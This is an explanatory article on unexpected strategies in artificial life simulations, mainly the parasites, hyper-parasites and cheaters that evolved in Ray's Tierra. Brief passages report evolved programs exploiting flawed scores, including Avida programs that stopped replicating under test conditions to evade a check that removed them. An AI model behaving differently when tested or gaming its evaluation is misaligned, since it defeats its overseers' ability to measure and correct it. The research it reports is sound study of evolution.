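# Unintended emergent behaviour in artificial life simulations

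## What is an artificial life simulation, and when is behaviour in one unintended?

An artificial life simulation is a computer world in which programs or simulated creatures reproduce, vary and compete. Biologists use these simulations to watch evolution happen faster than it can in living organisms, and engineers use the same methods to breed designs. Each individual is called a digital organism. Its offspring inherit its genome, which may be a list of program instructions or a coded plan for a body and a brain.

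Since about 1990, researchers have reported strategies in these simulations that nobody programmed. Some programs reproduced by running their neighbours' code, and others stopped copying themselves while being tested. Simulated creatures lived by eating their own young, and simulated bodies fell over instead of walking. People often call all of these strategies "unintended", although the designers' intentions differed considerably and some designers were delighted with the results.

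### Copying, variation and selection

According to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, evolution will occur in any medium that has replication, variation and competition. Lehman, Clune and colleagues start from the same conditions in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a 2020 collection of 32 first-hand accounts from the field.

Suppose a computer's memory has room for 1,000 programs, and each program only copies itself, one instruction per step. The usual program is 80 instructions long, so it makes a copy every 80 steps. A copying error then produces a working program of 60 instructions, which makes a copy every 60 steps. To stop the memory overflowing, the computer deletes a random program for every new one. Without deletions, the long type would double three times in 240 steps and the short type four times. Deletions affect both types alike, so the ratio of short programs to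 long ones doubles every 240 steps. Unless random deletions wipe it out early, the short type fills half the memory after about 2,400 steps and nearly all of it after 4,800.

Short programs spread through implicit selection, in which the software contains no score and whatever survives and copies itself becomes more common. The designer still influences which programs spread by setting the rules of the world. Here, copying took one step per instruction, so shorter programs needed fewer steps to copy themselves. A rule granting longer programs proportionally more steps would have cancelled this advantage.

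Alternatively, the experimenter can write a fitness function, a score that decides which individuals the computer copies. Lehman and colleagues compare this to breeding horses by mating the fastest ones. If the experimenter in the example had scored programs on how many sums they got right, and copied only the top tenth, length would not have mattered. This method can go wrong when the score does not match what the experimenter wanted. Implicit selection has no explicit target, but its rules can still reward something the designer never considered.

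### Four simulations

Thomas Ray, a tropical ecologist, built Tierra, a simulated computer in which programs evolve. A run begins with one hand-written program of 80 instructions that can only copy itself (Ray, 1991, *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*). Its descendants compete for memory and for processor time, which serves as their energy. The system introduces random errors and, when memory fills, kills mainly old and malfunctioning programs.

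Avida, which Chris Adami and Titus Brown developed a few years later, also runs self-replicating programs, but places them on a two-dimensional grid. Its users can set tasks, such as logical operations on numbers, and a program that performs them gets extra processor time. In *From Artificial Evolution to Artificial Life*, a doctoral thesis that reviews these systems, Taylor (1999) observes that Avida in effect has two measures of fitness, one of them unrelated to a program's ability to copy itself.

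Larry Yaeger created Polyworld while at Apple. *Computational Genetics, Physiology, Metabolism, Neural Systems, Learning, Vision, and Behavior or PolyWorld* describes a flat world where creatures with small neural networks for brains see, move, eat, fight and mate. Every action uses energy, and a creature that runs out dies.

Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures in a world with simulated physics. Each creature had a body made of jointed blocks and a network that drove its joints. The computer tested several hundred creatures on a task such as swimming or walking, kept the most successful, and copied, combined and randomly altered their genes to make the next generation (Sims, 1994, *Evolved Virtual Creatures*).

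A procedure called a genetic algorithm copies Sims's creatures, which affect the copying only through the scores they earn. Tierra's programs are full self-replicators, as are Avida's. Each Tierra program measures its own length, claims a free block of memory and writes a duplicate into it, instruction by instruction.

Ray thought this difference was decisive. He argued that if the simulator does the copying, it must also fix in advance how selection works, and evolution can never be as inventive as it is in nature. Polyworld does not fit this argument well. Its creatures do not copy their own genes either; when two of them overlap and both activate their mating behaviour, Yaeger's program mixes the parents' genes and produces a child. Yet in an established population, breeding does not depend on a score. *Sexual Swimmers*, a paper on simulated swimmers that find their own mates, puts its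 system in the same group as Polyworld for this reason. It describes a world where "fitness equals reproduction" and contrasts this with Sims's designed objectives. So it seems better to distinguish what performs the copying from what determines who gets copied.

A single simulation can use both kinds of selection, as Polyworld does. A random starting population usually cannot sustain itself, so Yaeger wrote a temporary fitness function that rewarded eating, mating, living a full lifespan, dying with energy in reserve and moving. The program used this function to choose parents whenever the population fell below a minimum. Once the organisms produced enough offspring on their own to sustain the population, the program stopped using the function, and selection depended only on survival and mating. Some runs never needed the function, while others relied on it throughout.

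### Core War and VENUS

Problems with two earlier systems explain much of Tierra's design. One was Core War, a game introduced by A. K. Dewdney in 1984, in which programs fight for control of a shared memory. Its programs can copy themselves but, as Ray noted, they do not evolve, because a random change to ordinary machine code nearly always breaks it. Ray attributed this partly to the size of the language. One version of Core War's language has ten basic instructions, but each can carry numbers that point to places in memory. Ray calculated that including those numbers brings the total to around 10<sup>11</sup> instructions, compared with 32 in Tierra.

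VENUS belongs to a family of systems, collectively Coreworld, in which Steen Rasmussen and colleagues took the Core War idea and added random errors and a local supply of "resource" that instructions needed in order to run. In some Coreworld experiments they placed a single hand-written self-replicator in the memory. Taylor reports that its descendants soon malfunctioned and died out, partly because of the errors and partly because they copied themselves on top of one another. This was less of a setback than it sounds, since Rasmussen's group mainly wanted to see cooperative structures arise without anyone writing them. (Nor was this the beginning of the field: Taylor traces evolution experiments on computers back to Nils Aall Barricelli in 1953.)

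Ray protected each program's memory so that no other program could write to it. He also replaced numeric addresses with template addressing, in which a jump leads to the nearest stretch of code that complements a given pattern. When he presented his approach to the artificial life group at Los Alamos and Santa Fe in October 1989, only Rasmussen had full faith in it. Ray (1993) recalls in *How I created life in a virtual universe* that the others told him random changes to program code would yield only junk.

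### Three senses of "unintended"

Ray took the warning seriously and expected to spend years redesigning the system before anything interesting happened, but parasites appeared on the first night that his program ran freely, 3 January 1990. He had not programmed them, but he had wanted something of the sort since his student days, when he first imagined a "digital jungle" of evolving programs. The behaviour was therefore *not programmed but hoped for*, and he was surprised by how soon it came and how rich it was. The evidence for his expectations is his own recollection, published afterwards, though he would have had little reason to plan for years of work if he had expected quick success.

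Taylor gives a further reason to be less surprised. He suggests that most of the interesting behaviour in Tierra evolved because the language already contained the means for it, and that parasites look less remarkable once one considers how jumps work. His argument has considerable merit. Ray's protection covered only writing, so any program could still read and run its neighbour's code, and Ray himself wrote that the operating system and instruction set would determine whether relationships such as parasite and host were possible. But the first program had no code for exploiting its neighbours in this way, and Ray could not have used Taylor's objection to predict how the parasites would work or what would evolve in response.

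In Yaeger's simulation, by contrast, the behaviour was *unforeseen and unwelcome*. For a while the only populations were colonies that stayed in one place, where creatures bred with, killed and ate one another. On *Polyworld Movies*, a web page of annotated recordings, he writes that this "began to worry" him, and that he had "unwittingly" given the creatures an easy supply of mates and energy. Such a strategy is an exploit, meaning that it increases reproduction or score through a gap that the designer did not mean to leave.

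Two other well-known cases are of the same kind as Yaeger's. Sims scored his first land creatures on their average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. He hoped for legs or snakelike motion, but got tall, rigid bodies that fell over. In Avida, Charles Ofria set up a test to remove any mutant that copied itself faster than its parent, and the population evolved into programs that did not copy themselves under test conditions.

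The remaining sense is *dependent on a software bug*. Some of Sims's swimmers moved at impossible speeds by twitching small body parts, because his first method for calculating motion built up errors when movement was fast, and the errors pushed the creatures along. Sims could remove this advantage by fixing the physics without changing the score. That would not have worked for the toppling bodies, which exploited the score itself, since a tall tower would fall over even in a flawless simulator.

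The border is not always this clear. Polyworld created the energy it gave to newborn creatures from nothing, which one might call a bug in the world's physics. But Yaeger's code did what he had written it to do, and he had missed a consequence, so it seems more natural to class the result as unforeseen and unwelcome.

Lehman and colleagues sort their cases along similar lines. They put Sims's toppling bodies and Ofria's test under "misspecified fitness functions" and the twitching swimmers under "unintended debugging". They put Tierra's parasites under "convergence with biology", with results that resemble something in nature rather than those that thwarted a researcher. They define surprise as an outcome that differs significantly from what the experimenter expected, so whether an outcome is surprising depends partly on the experimenter. They warn that most of these outcomes look obvious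 in hindsight.

### Predation, cannibalism and parasitism

Yaeger wrote that predation was "designed into PW [Polyworld] from the beginning". He gave every creature seven basic actions, each controlled by one output neuron: eating, mating, fighting, moving, turning, changing the width of its field of view, and changing the brightness of a patch on its front. He also made every dead creature turn into food. He left open when and how strongly each neuron would fire, and therefore what sort of life a creature would lead. Another early population used the same seven actions to run straight ahead at full speed, always ready to eat and mate. The colonies that worried Yaeger were also built from parts he had supplied, but he did not expect the way of life that resulted.

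The case for novelty is stronger in Tierra, because none of the 32 instructions in its language is for attacking or exploiting anything. They do things like move data, add one to a number or jump to another piece of code.

Biological words have narrower meanings in these systems than in nature. In Polyworld, *predation* means that one creature attacks another until the victim's health energy reaches zero, and can then eat the remains. Tierra has no equivalent, because its programs cannot overwrite one another and only the operating system can kill them.

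*Cannibalism* is killing and eating one's own kind, which is loosely defined in Polyworld. Yaeger used "species" for a group of creatures that behave alike, and had not tried to measure the genetic differences between such groups. The label "cannibal" is still safe enough, because the creatures in question stayed close to their parents and offspring and ate them.

A *parasite* is an organism that can reproduce only by using another organism's code or resources. Ray tested for this by placing a suspected parasite in an empty memory, where it failed to copy itself, and then beside a normal program, where it succeeded. This kind of parasite runs its host's copying code, and the host continues to reproduce. Ray found that the parasites harmed their hosts only by competing with them for memory and processor time.

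## How did parasites arise in Tierra?

The first parasites in Tierra came from programs that measured their own length incorrectly. On most computers this error would only have produced broken programs, but it could produce working parasites in Tierra because of how the system stores, runs and deletes its organisms.

### Memory and templates

Tierra's memory, which Ray called the soup, usually held 60,000 instructions. Each organism occupied one block of it and had its own simulated processor. The processor contained four registers (slots that each held one number), a small stack for storing numbers temporarily, and a pointer to the next instruction. It carried out that instruction, then moved the pointer forward by one unless the instruction was a jump.

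Each of the 32 instructions takes five bits, and none contains a number. A program that needs the number 4 has to build it by setting a register to zero, flipping the lowest bit to get 1, and shifting the bits left twice, which doubles the number each time.

Jumps also have to work without numbers. Two of the 32 instructions, written here as 0 and 1, do nothing when run and serve only as markers. If the markers 0001 follow a jump, the system searches outward in both directions for the nearest 1110, the pattern with every 0 and 1 swapped, and the pointer continues from the end of that pattern. If the system finds no match within a set distance, usually 200 to 400 instructions, it ignores the jump and records an error. Ray borrowed this method, called template addressing, from molecular biology, where proteins can bind without using each other's location because they drift together and their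 shapes fit.

The search can extend beyond the organism's own block. An organism can write only to that block and to one other that it has claimed for its offspring, but it can read and run code in other organisms' blocks. Ray compared this protection to a semi-permeable membrane. When a program tries to jump to a piece of code that it lacks, the pointer may therefore land in a neighbour that has it.

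### The slicer, the reaper and mutation

The slicer is the part of Tierra's operating system that shares out processor time. It goes round the organisms in a circle and lets each run a few instructions per turn. The experimenter decides how the length of a turn depends on the length of the program:

turn length ∝ (program length)<sup>p</sup>

If *p* is 0, every turn is the same length, so short programs copy themselves faster. If *p* is 1, turns grow in proportion to the program's length and that advantage disappears. If *p* is above 1, long programs do better. In *Complexity of Networks (reprise)*, Standish (2009) adapted Tierra to study its food webs and settled on a value of about 0.95, which slightly favoured short programs. At values much above that, the organisms grew too large.

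The reaper starts killing organisms when the memory is 80% full. It keeps them in a queue, with newborns joining at the bottom, and kills the one at the top. An organism that causes an error, for example by jumping to a pattern that the system cannot find, usually moves up one place. Two instructions are hard to carry out without an error, and an organism that succeeds with them can move down. When the reaper kills an organism, it takes away its processor and its claim to its memory, but the code stays there until something overwrites it.

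Variation comes from random errors. Ray generally set the system to flip one bit somewhere in the soup for every 10,000 instructions run, and one bit in the new copies for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. With programs of 80 instructions, the copying errors alone would alter roughly one new copy in every 12 to 31. Instructions also occasionally give the wrong result, so that a command to add one adds two, or nothing.

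### How the ancestor copies itself

Ray wrote the first organism, which he called the ancestor, to help him debug the simulator. Of its 80 instructions, 48 are markers. Ray, in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, a later version of his 1991 paper, lists the whole program. Its instructions, numbered from 0, fall into five parts:

| Instructions | Opening pattern | What the part does |
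|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 1111 | Marks the beginning |
| 4–22 | none | Measures the program |
| 23–39 | 1101 | Claims memory, calls the copying procedure, releases the offspring |
| 40–74 | 1100 | Copies the program |
| 75–79 | 1110 | Marks the end |

The ancestor first finds its length, 80, by searching backward for 1111 and forward for 1110 and subtracting one address from the other. It then claims a free block of 80 places and calls the copying procedure by searching for 1100.

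The copying procedure is a loop that copies one instruction, subtracts one from the number remaining, checks whether that number has reached zero, moves both addresses along by one and jumps back to the start. Each round takes ten steps, partly because the processor has to pass over some markers. When nothing remains to copy, the pointer returns to the part of the program that called the procedure. The next instruction there releases the offspring, which gets its own processor, and the parent can no longer write in the offspring's block.

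The first copy takes 839 steps, nearly 800 of them in the loop. Later copies take 813, because the parent reuses its measurements.

Ray's laptop ran about 12 million Tierra instructions an hour. A single ancestor and its descendants filled the soup to 80% in about 400,000 instructions, which would take two minutes at that speed. The soup then held about 375 adults and their unfinished offspring. Most organisms reproduced only once before the reaper killed them.

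### The 45-instruction parasite

In *Artificial life*, a journalist's book about the field, Levy (1992) describes the bar chart that Ray watched during the first run. A type with 79 instructions overtook the ancestor, and slightly shorter ones followed. Then a bar began to grow for organisms with only 45 instructions, although Ray thought that a program needed at least 60 or so to copy itself.

He was right that this program could not replicate alone, because it had no copying procedure. But his estimate of the minimum size was too high, since evolution later produced a self-replicator of just 22 instructions.

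Mutations in Tierra change instructions but never add or remove them, so they cannot shorten a program directly. They can, however, make a program measure its own length incorrectly. In Ray's example, a mutation flips the lowest bit of instruction 42, the third marker in the pattern 1100 that opens the copying procedure. This changes the pattern to 1110, which marks the end of the program.

What follows is quite mechanical:

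1. The mutant has all 80 instructions. When it searches forward for its end, the system meets the false end marker at instructions 40–43 before it reaches the real one at 75–78.
2. The mutant therefore calculates its length as 45. This figure includes one instruction after the marker, because the ancestor has a separator there and always counts it.
3. It claims a block of 45 places and calls the copying procedure by searching for 1100.
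4. A neighbour's copying procedure copies instructions 0 to 44 into the new block.
5. The offspring has the code for measuring itself, claiming memory and releasing offspring. Of the copying procedure it has only the opening pattern, now altered, and the single instruction that follows it. When it tries to reproduce, it too has to use a neighbour's procedure.

It follows from Ray's listing, though he does not say so, that the 80-instruction mutant already needs a neighbour's copying code. The pattern 1100 occurs only once in the ancestor, and the mutation destroyed it. The mutant therefore cannot find its own copying code, although it still carries nearly all of it.

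The offspring inherits the false end marker, which is now in the right place because the program does end there. It therefore measures itself as 45 instructions long, and so do its descendants.

The system's manual, *Tierra.doc 17-3-98 documentation for the Tierra Simulator* (Ray, 1998), shows one of these parasites partway through copying itself. Its own code starts at address 12,595, but its pointer is at 12,572, inside another program. The stack apparently holds the address to which the pointer will return, 12,628. That address holds instruction 33 of the parasite's own code, the instruction that releases a finished offspring.

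Tierra's parasites depended on template addressing. If the ancestor had called its copying procedure by a fixed distance, such as "jump forward 12 places", the pointer of a 45-instruction program would have landed in its own truncated code and run off the end. Lehman and colleagues trace all of Tierra's ecological interactions to templates.

### How likely was the accident?

The parasite depends on a flip of one particular bit among the ancestor's 400, and a log in the manual can be used to estimate how often that would happen. In a run that started with a single ancestor, 3,644 organisms were born during the first four million instructions, and copying errors flipped about one bit for every 630 instructions copied. Each instruction has five bits, so an error should hit this particular bit in about one birth in 3,150, or roughly once during those four million instructions. Flips elsewhere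 in the soup would add a little to this. The next entry in the log records the 45-instruction parasite, which already had 14 adults in a population of about 380.

Ray may have picked this single run because it was a good illustration, but he wrote that parasites typically begin to emerge within the first few million instructions, and Levy reports that they kept appearing in later runs.

Ray's stored collection of evolved programs, like the log and the listing, fits his explanation. It contains 191 different programs with exactly 45 instructions, but only 7 with 44 and 7 with 46. If parasites came from many kinds of random damage, their lengths would probably vary more. The figures don't show how often the accident happened, because many of the 191 could be slightly altered descendants of the same parasite. But anyone can check Ray's central claim by reading 80 lines of code.

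### What the host loses

The copying procedure copies whichever program the processor's registers point to, from the address in one register to the address in another. Each processor has its own registers, so when the parasite's processor runs the host's procedure, those registers contain the parasite's addresses and the procedure copies the parasite.

Meanwhile the host's processor carries on with its own work. Two processors can run the same code at the same time, and the parasite cannot alter the code that it runs. The host therefore loses neither instructions nor processor time. Ray used the term "commensal" for these parasites, which in biology describes an organism that benefits from another without directly harming it. Lehman and colleagues call the relationship "informational" parasitism, since the parasite gets only the use of some code. (Some later organisms did take over other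 organisms' processors, and those did far more damage.)

Competition can still hurt the hosts badly when parasites are common. A parasite has only 45 instructions to copy. At ten steps each, plus the same overhead as the ancestor, its first copy should take about 490 steps, compared with 839 for the ancestor. If the slicer gives every organism equal turns, the parasite reproduces in less than three-fifths of the time. Once the soup is full, the reaper has to make room for every newborn, so a burst of parasite births pushes hosts to the top of its queue sooner.

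This advantage depends on how the experimenter sets the slicer. With *p* at 1, the parasite's turns would be 56% as long as the ancestor's, but it would need only about 58% as many steps to make its first copy. These differences nearly cancel out, and the parasite would still need a host nearby. Ray's detailed ecological studies all used settings that favoured small programs. He chose those settings to reward efficient copying, but they also gave parasites a clear advantage in spreading.

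Two programs can also rely on each other's code. Ray cut the ancestor by hand into two incomplete programs, one with 46 instructions and the other with 64. Neither could reproduce alone, but together they both reproduced and formed a stable partnership. He did not know whether such partnerships ever evolved without his help.

### Population cycles

To study how hosts and parasites affect each other's numbers, Ray switched off mutation, so that the populations could change while the programs stayed the same. Evolution continued anyway, because parasites also jumbled the code of the organisms around them. Ray had not worked out exactly how, but he suspected that parasites run dead and half-copied code as readily as living code. He therefore added a rule that offspring had to have the same code as their parents.

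When Ray put the 45-instruction parasite in a soup with the ancestor, neither eliminated the other, and their numbers rose and fell in a cycle. While hosts are plentiful, almost every parasite has a copying procedure within its search distance, and the parasites multiply faster than the hosts. As parasites fill the soup, hosts become scarce, and more parasites are out of range of a copying procedure. Their calls fail, so they stop reproducing. Each failed call also counts as an error and moves the parasite up the reaper's queue, so it dies sooner. This frees space for the hosts, and the cycle starts again.

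Ray compared this to the Lotka–Volterra cycle, named after two scientists who modelled predators and prey in the 1920s. In their equations, predators multiply while prey are abundant, eat too many of them, and then starve until the prey recover. Tierra's parasites crowd out their hosts instead of eating them, and are then, as Ray put it, "starved for information".

The reaper and the search distance both limit the parasites, though neither was designed to. If a parasite could search the whole soup, it would find a host much more easily when hosts were rare, and the limit on parasites would be weaker.

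### Parasites and diversity

Ray also studied whether parasites affect how many kinds of host can coexist. He first tested hosts against each other without parasites, starting with one organism of each type. A 79-instruction type coexisted with types of 80 and 81 instructions, and their populations rose and fell in small, regular cycles. With an 82-instruction type, the cycle broke down after about four million executed instructions and the population sizes became chaotic, though neither type had an advantage. The 79-instruction type had a clear advantage over a 90-instruction type, and a 93-instruction type died out after about six million executed instructions.

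The number of steps a type needed to copy itself mattered as well as its length. One type with 89 instructions needed about 40% more steps than normal, and it disappeared within a million steps of the simulation.

For the main experiment, Ray built a community of hosts of 20 different lengths and let it run for 30 million instructions. Only the eight shortest lengths survived. He then set up the same community again and added the 45-instruction parasite. This time, 15 host lengths survived, along with the parasite.

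Ray's accounts differ on how long the second run lasted. The 1991 paper gives 35 million instructions, while the later version and *ECOLOGY* (Ray, 1995), a copy of the same passage on his website, give 30 million for both runs. This makes little difference to the result, because types were dying out over time and an extra five million instructions would, if anything, have left fewer of them.

A more serious weakness is that the comparison had only one run on each side. Ray's own trials had shown that competition between hosts of similar length could become chaotic, in which case a small early difference can decide which types remain at the end. Without repeated runs, one cannot tell how much of the gap between eight and 15 came from the parasite rather than chance. Ray was more confident, telling Levy that the presence of a predator "doubles the diversity", just as in natural communities.

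Ray's explanation was that the parasite holds back the dominant host and so keeps it from driving out weaker ones. Ecologists call this a keystone effect. It happens in nature, but it is not obvious how it would work in Tierra. The parasite takes nothing from the host whose code it runs, and the reaper does not target the most common type. Perhaps parasites do best where the dominant host is densest and crowd it out there, but his description of the experiment does not establish this.

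A later dissertation, *Increase and Maintenance of Community Diversity by Positive Frequency-dependent Predation*, studied the question with hand-designed predators. Unlike Ray's parasite, these predators took processor time from their prey and needed it to survive. They too produced cycles much like those of Lotka and Volterra. With mutation switched off, several competing types of prey coexisted stably if the predators attacked the most common type disproportionately often, but not if they attacked each type in proportion to its numbers. Adding an exploiter therefore does not by itself preserve diversity, and Ray's result would require the parasite to hit common hosts disproportionately hard, or some other mechanism with the same effect.

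## What evolved in Tierra once there were parasites?

With mutation switched off, the ancestor and the 45-instruction parasite could coexist indefinitely. In ordinary runs, both kept evolving. Hosts with 79 instructions sometimes dominated the soup for long periods. Parasites repeatedly appeared during these periods but failed to spread.

### Resistant hosts

Ray tested one of these hosts, 0079aab, by placing a single 45-instruction parasite between two copies of it. (His names give a program's length and then a three-letter code, so the ancestor is 0080aaa.) The parasite reproduced a little at first but soon died out, whereas it survived in the same test with the ancestor.

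He did not explain how the resistance worked. 0079aab seems more likely to have made parasitism less productive than to have prevented it. If the host's copying procedure had opened with a different pattern, the parasite's search for 1100 would have found nothing, and the parasite should not have reproduced at all.

Parasites with 51 instructions occasionally invaded soups that these hosts dominated. One of them, 0051aao, was a direct descendant of the original parasite, with seven new instructions in place of instruction 39. Bit flips cannot insert code, so the new instructions may have come from the jumbling that parasites cause. When Ray put 0051aao with 0079aab, the two entered a stable cycle. He tried 14 other parasites of the same length and none could invade, so length alone did not overcome the resistance. He did not work out what the seven new instructions did.

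The contest between hosts and parasites could go on for a long time. *A Computational Approach to Evolutionary Biology* (Ray, 1995) describes a run of a billion instructions in which hosts were always present but parasites vanished and returned. Ten programs each made up at least a fifth of the population at some point, and nine of them were parasites. Ray thought parasites disappeared when hosts evolved defences, and returned when parasites overcame those defences or hosts lost them. This is plausible, but in this case he inferred the defences from the population record without testing individual hosts.

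The same run complicates his earlier finding that a parasite preserved diversity. Genetic diversity fell most sharply when parasites reappeared after an absence, because a successful new type filled much of the memory and displaced other types. Diversity then recovered about as quickly as it had fallen. In the earlier experiment, mutation was turned off, so no improved parasite could appear and cause such a collapse.

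### Hyper-parasites

The first parasites used a host's code but not its processor. A hyper-parasite takes over a parasite's processor and uses it to reproduce itself. Ray's example, 0080gai, is the same length as the ancestor but differs from it in 19 instructions. It can also reproduce without parasites nearby.

Two changes make the capture possible. The copying procedure no longer returns the pointer to the program that called it, but jumps into 0080gai's own reproduction loop. 0080gai also measures itself again after every copy, whereas the ancestor measures itself only once.

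So when a parasite calls this procedure, its pointer stays inside 0080gai and soon reaches the measuring code. That code puts 0080gai's address and length into the parasite's registers, replacing the parasite's own. From then on, the parasite's processor makes copies of 0080gai.

A program living alone gains nothing from measuring again. In the ancestor, it would add about 26 steps, or roughly 3%, to each later copy. If it added a similar share in 0080gai, a single captured processor would easily make up for it. Each parasite that called the procedure gave 0080gai another processor, so parasites helped to multiply the program that was replacing them. Ray reports that hyper-parasites drove the parasites and all the other types to extinction.

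### Cooperators and cheaters

Hyper-parasites replaced everything else, so the surviving programs were closely related and had similar code. Ray thought this favoured cooperation. Biologists often explain cooperation among animals in the same way. An animal that helps close relatives can spread its own genes, because the relatives probably carry them too.

The next type to dominate had 61 instructions and could reproduce only in groups. Ray called these programs social hyper-parasites. After making a copy, a program such as 0061acg has to return to its beginning to measure itself again, but it jumps to a pattern that occurs at its end. This works only if a similar program lies just before it in memory. The jump then lands in that neighbour's tail, and the instruction pointer runs off the end of the neighbour into the beginning of 0061acg.

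This arrangement seems to have spread because it allowed programs to be shorter. The social programs were 24% shorter than the ancestor, partly because they marked places in their code with patterns of three instructions instead of four. Three instructions give only eight possible patterns, compared with 16 for four, but the programs could make some patterns serve two purposes by using one another's.

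Uniformity would help simply because an identical neighbour has the right pattern in the right place, so Ray's appeal to relatedness may be unnecessary. Relatedness matters in animals because helping usually puts the helper at a disadvantage. Here the neighbour loses nothing when a pointer passes through its tail, just as the first hosts lost nothing when a parasite ran their code.

Cheaters could also exploit this arrangement. One, the 27-instruction program 0027aab, could do so if it lay between two social programs. When the pointer ran off the end of the first, it entered the cheater instead of the second. The cheater put its own address and length into the registers, then sent the pointer into the second program at a point after the measuring code. The second program's copying code then copied the cheater.

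The cheater needed no copying code of its own and was less than half as long as the programs it exploited. Ray called it a hyper-hyper-parasite and wrote that such programs eventually invaded the social populations.

Ray's evidence for these mechanisms is fairly strong, because it consists of particular programs and diagrams of how the pointer moves through them. How regularly the whole sequence occurs is much less certain, because he did not report how many runs produced hyper-parasites, cooperators and cheaters in succession.

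### What happened in long runs

Ray's longest early runs lasted up to 2.86 billion instructions. He set the slicer to favour neither short nor long programs, and let jumps search up to 10,000 instructions away. Programs 80 to 89 instructions long dominated for between 178 million and 1.44 billion instructions, depending on the run. Then, within one or two million instructions, programs about 400 to 800 instructions long took over.

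These longer programs also alternated between long quiet periods, when one or two lengths dominated, and turbulent ones. In the most turbulent periods, many programs could reproduce but none had offspring of its own length. Ray compared the pattern to punctuated equilibrium, the theory of the palaeontologists Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould that species change little for long periods and then change quickly.

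Ray later ran Tierra with four slightly different instruction sets. Two produced only gradual change, a third produced mostly gradual change with an occasional burst, and only the fourth showed clear stasis and sudden change. The pattern therefore depends on details of the programming language, and its appearance in some runs is weak evidence about evolution in general.

When Ray set the slicer to favour large programs, their lengths usually rose steadily rather than in jumps and levelled off in the upper hundreds of instructions. In one run they passed 23,000.

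Longer programs were not necessarily more complex. Standish, in *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, measured complexity by asking how much of a program could change without altering its behaviour. In simplified form, his measure is:

complexity = *L* − log<sub>32</sub>(*M*)

Here *L* is the program's length and *M* is the number of programs of that length that behave the same way. If 20 of a program's 80 instructions can be anything, there are 32<sup>20</sup> equivalent programs, and the complexity is 80 − 20 = 60 instructions.

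Standish made programs from a single run interact in pairs, compared their behaviour, and found 26 distinct types. Over six billion executed instructions, program lengths grew from 80 to 526 instructions, but complexity showed no sign of increasing. A simpler count of the positions that affected behaviour gave 62 for the ancestor and only 28 for a 397-instruction program that appeared much later. Most of the added code apparently did nothing. Standish cautioned that the run was not especially long and that the results depended on how he defined behaviour.

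Two of Ray's communities died out after long periods. In one, a chaotic phase left only a few programs that could reproduce, and their offspring were sterile. Both communities died shortly after the dominant programs grew from around 400 instructions to between 700 and 1,400. Ray suspected that mutation had overwhelmed them, because he had not lowered the mutation rate as they grew.

This is plausible because, at Ray's usual rates, a 1,000-instruction program would have about 0.4 to 1 errors per copy, more than 12 times as many as the ancestor. In later experiments, he set the rates so that mutation hit either half or all of the organisms in each generation, and many of those communities died too. However, errors in code that does nothing are harmless, so if the programs that died out contained as much idle code as Standish's, mutation would have threatened them less than their length suggests.

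### Short programs and faster loops

When Ray favoured small programs, they became shorter until they reached a limit. The shortest self-replicator in the original language had 22 instructions and needed 146 steps to copy itself, compared with 839 for the ancestor. In other runs, programs stopped shrinking at 27 or 30 instructions, even when the runs were extended.

Some programs also evolved loop unrolling, a technique human programmers use. The ancestor's ten-step loop spends some of its steps checking whether it has finished and jumping back. A program called 0072etq copied three instructions before jumping back, which took 18 steps, or six per instruction. Three of those steps only compensated for another adaptation, which doubled the program's share of processor time.

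Ray studied this most closely with his fourth instruction set, starting from an ancestor 82 instructions long. The table shows that ancestor and some of the programs that different runs ended with. The last column is length multiplied by cost per instruction.

| Length | Instructions copied per round | Steps per instruction | Steps per complete copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82 (ancestor) | 1 | 8.39 | 688 |
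| 43 | 3 | 3.33 | 143 |
| 35 | 3 | 3.49 | 122 |
| 26 | 2 | 3.73 | 97 |
| 24 | 2 | 3.96 | 95 |
| 23 | 1 | 4.96 | 114 |

The run that ended with a 43-instruction program had probably become stuck at an inferior solution, although an ingenious loop had evolved in it. Ray doubted that the runs ending with longer programs were stuck, because longer programs generally took fewer steps to copy each instruction. But when every program gets an equal share of processor time, the total number of steps needed to reproduce matters more. The 24-instruction program needed only 95, so it should have outbred the 43-instruction program, which needed 143.

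Parasites tended to die out as programs got shorter, in many runs by about the halfway point. Ray concluded that interactions between programs were harder to evolve once the code was very compact. Parasites lasted longer at lower mutation rates, where programs shortened more slowly.

### How much of this was new?

Taylor thought that Tierra's design made parasites easy to evolve. In his own system, Cosmos, programs could not normally read their neighbours' code. When he allowed them to, no parasites appeared in any of nine runs. He attributed this to Cosmos's more complicated reading mechanism, which no single mutation could exploit.

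Cosmos shows that access to other programs' code does not guarantee parasites. But the comparison was seriously flawed because the new mechanism also disrupted ordinary reproduction. About a fifth of the ancestor's offspring were faulty copies, up from about 1%. Taylor noted that this limited what could evolve, so it may be why no parasites appeared.

Taylor, in *Creativity in Evolution*, describes most innovations in systems like Tierra as "more-of-the-same", such as more efficient code. He contrasts them with the evolution of flight, new senses, or multicellular organisms. He thinks this is partly because Tierra's programs compete mainly for space. They can copy instructions without using up any material, so they never need to eat one another, and a host is useful to a parasite only as a source of code.

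The criticism is strongest for the first parasites. Hyper-parasites take processor time, not just code, and 0080gai needed two changes that worked together, so later types were not necessarily as easy to produce as a parasite. Still, every type in the sequence depended on pointers passing between programs, which Ray's rules had allowed from the start.

Ray used a different standard for novelty, borrowed from the theorist Peter Cariani, who held that something new emerges when a system stops behaving as the observer's model predicts. At first, success in Tierra depended only on copying efficiently under the slicer and reaper. Once programs began exploiting one another, success also depended on how well they did this and how well they defended themselves, and Ray had written no score for either.

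Ray also gave an example unrelated to parasites. In one run, programs evolved that had no marker at their end. They measured the distance from their beginning to a marker in the middle, then doubled it to get their length. The marker had come to indicate the middle of a program, though Ray had not designed any pattern to do that.

Even if these changes count as new, Tierra may not have been able to keep producing them. According to Maley's *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution*, Mark Bedau and colleagues argued in 1998 that no known artificial system showed the unbounded evolutionary activity found in the fossil record. Their statistics track whether a system keeps generating innovations that persist because they are useful. Maley then built toy models to meet this standard and found the successful ones so unimpressive that he concluded the measure was incomplete. His result weakens the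 case that a system that meets the standard is open-ended, but it gives no reason to discount a failure. Standish's measurements are more direct evidence about Tierra, and they also suggest that it stopped producing greater complexity.

By 1995 Ray accepted much of this. He wrote that a simple program of 20 to 60 instructions would always beat a complex one on a single computer, because nothing there rewarded a program for doing more than copying itself quickly. His answer was to spread Tierra across the internet, using spare processor time on many computers. This time would be plentiful where people were asleep and scarce where they were working, so programs that could detect these differences and move would have an advantage.

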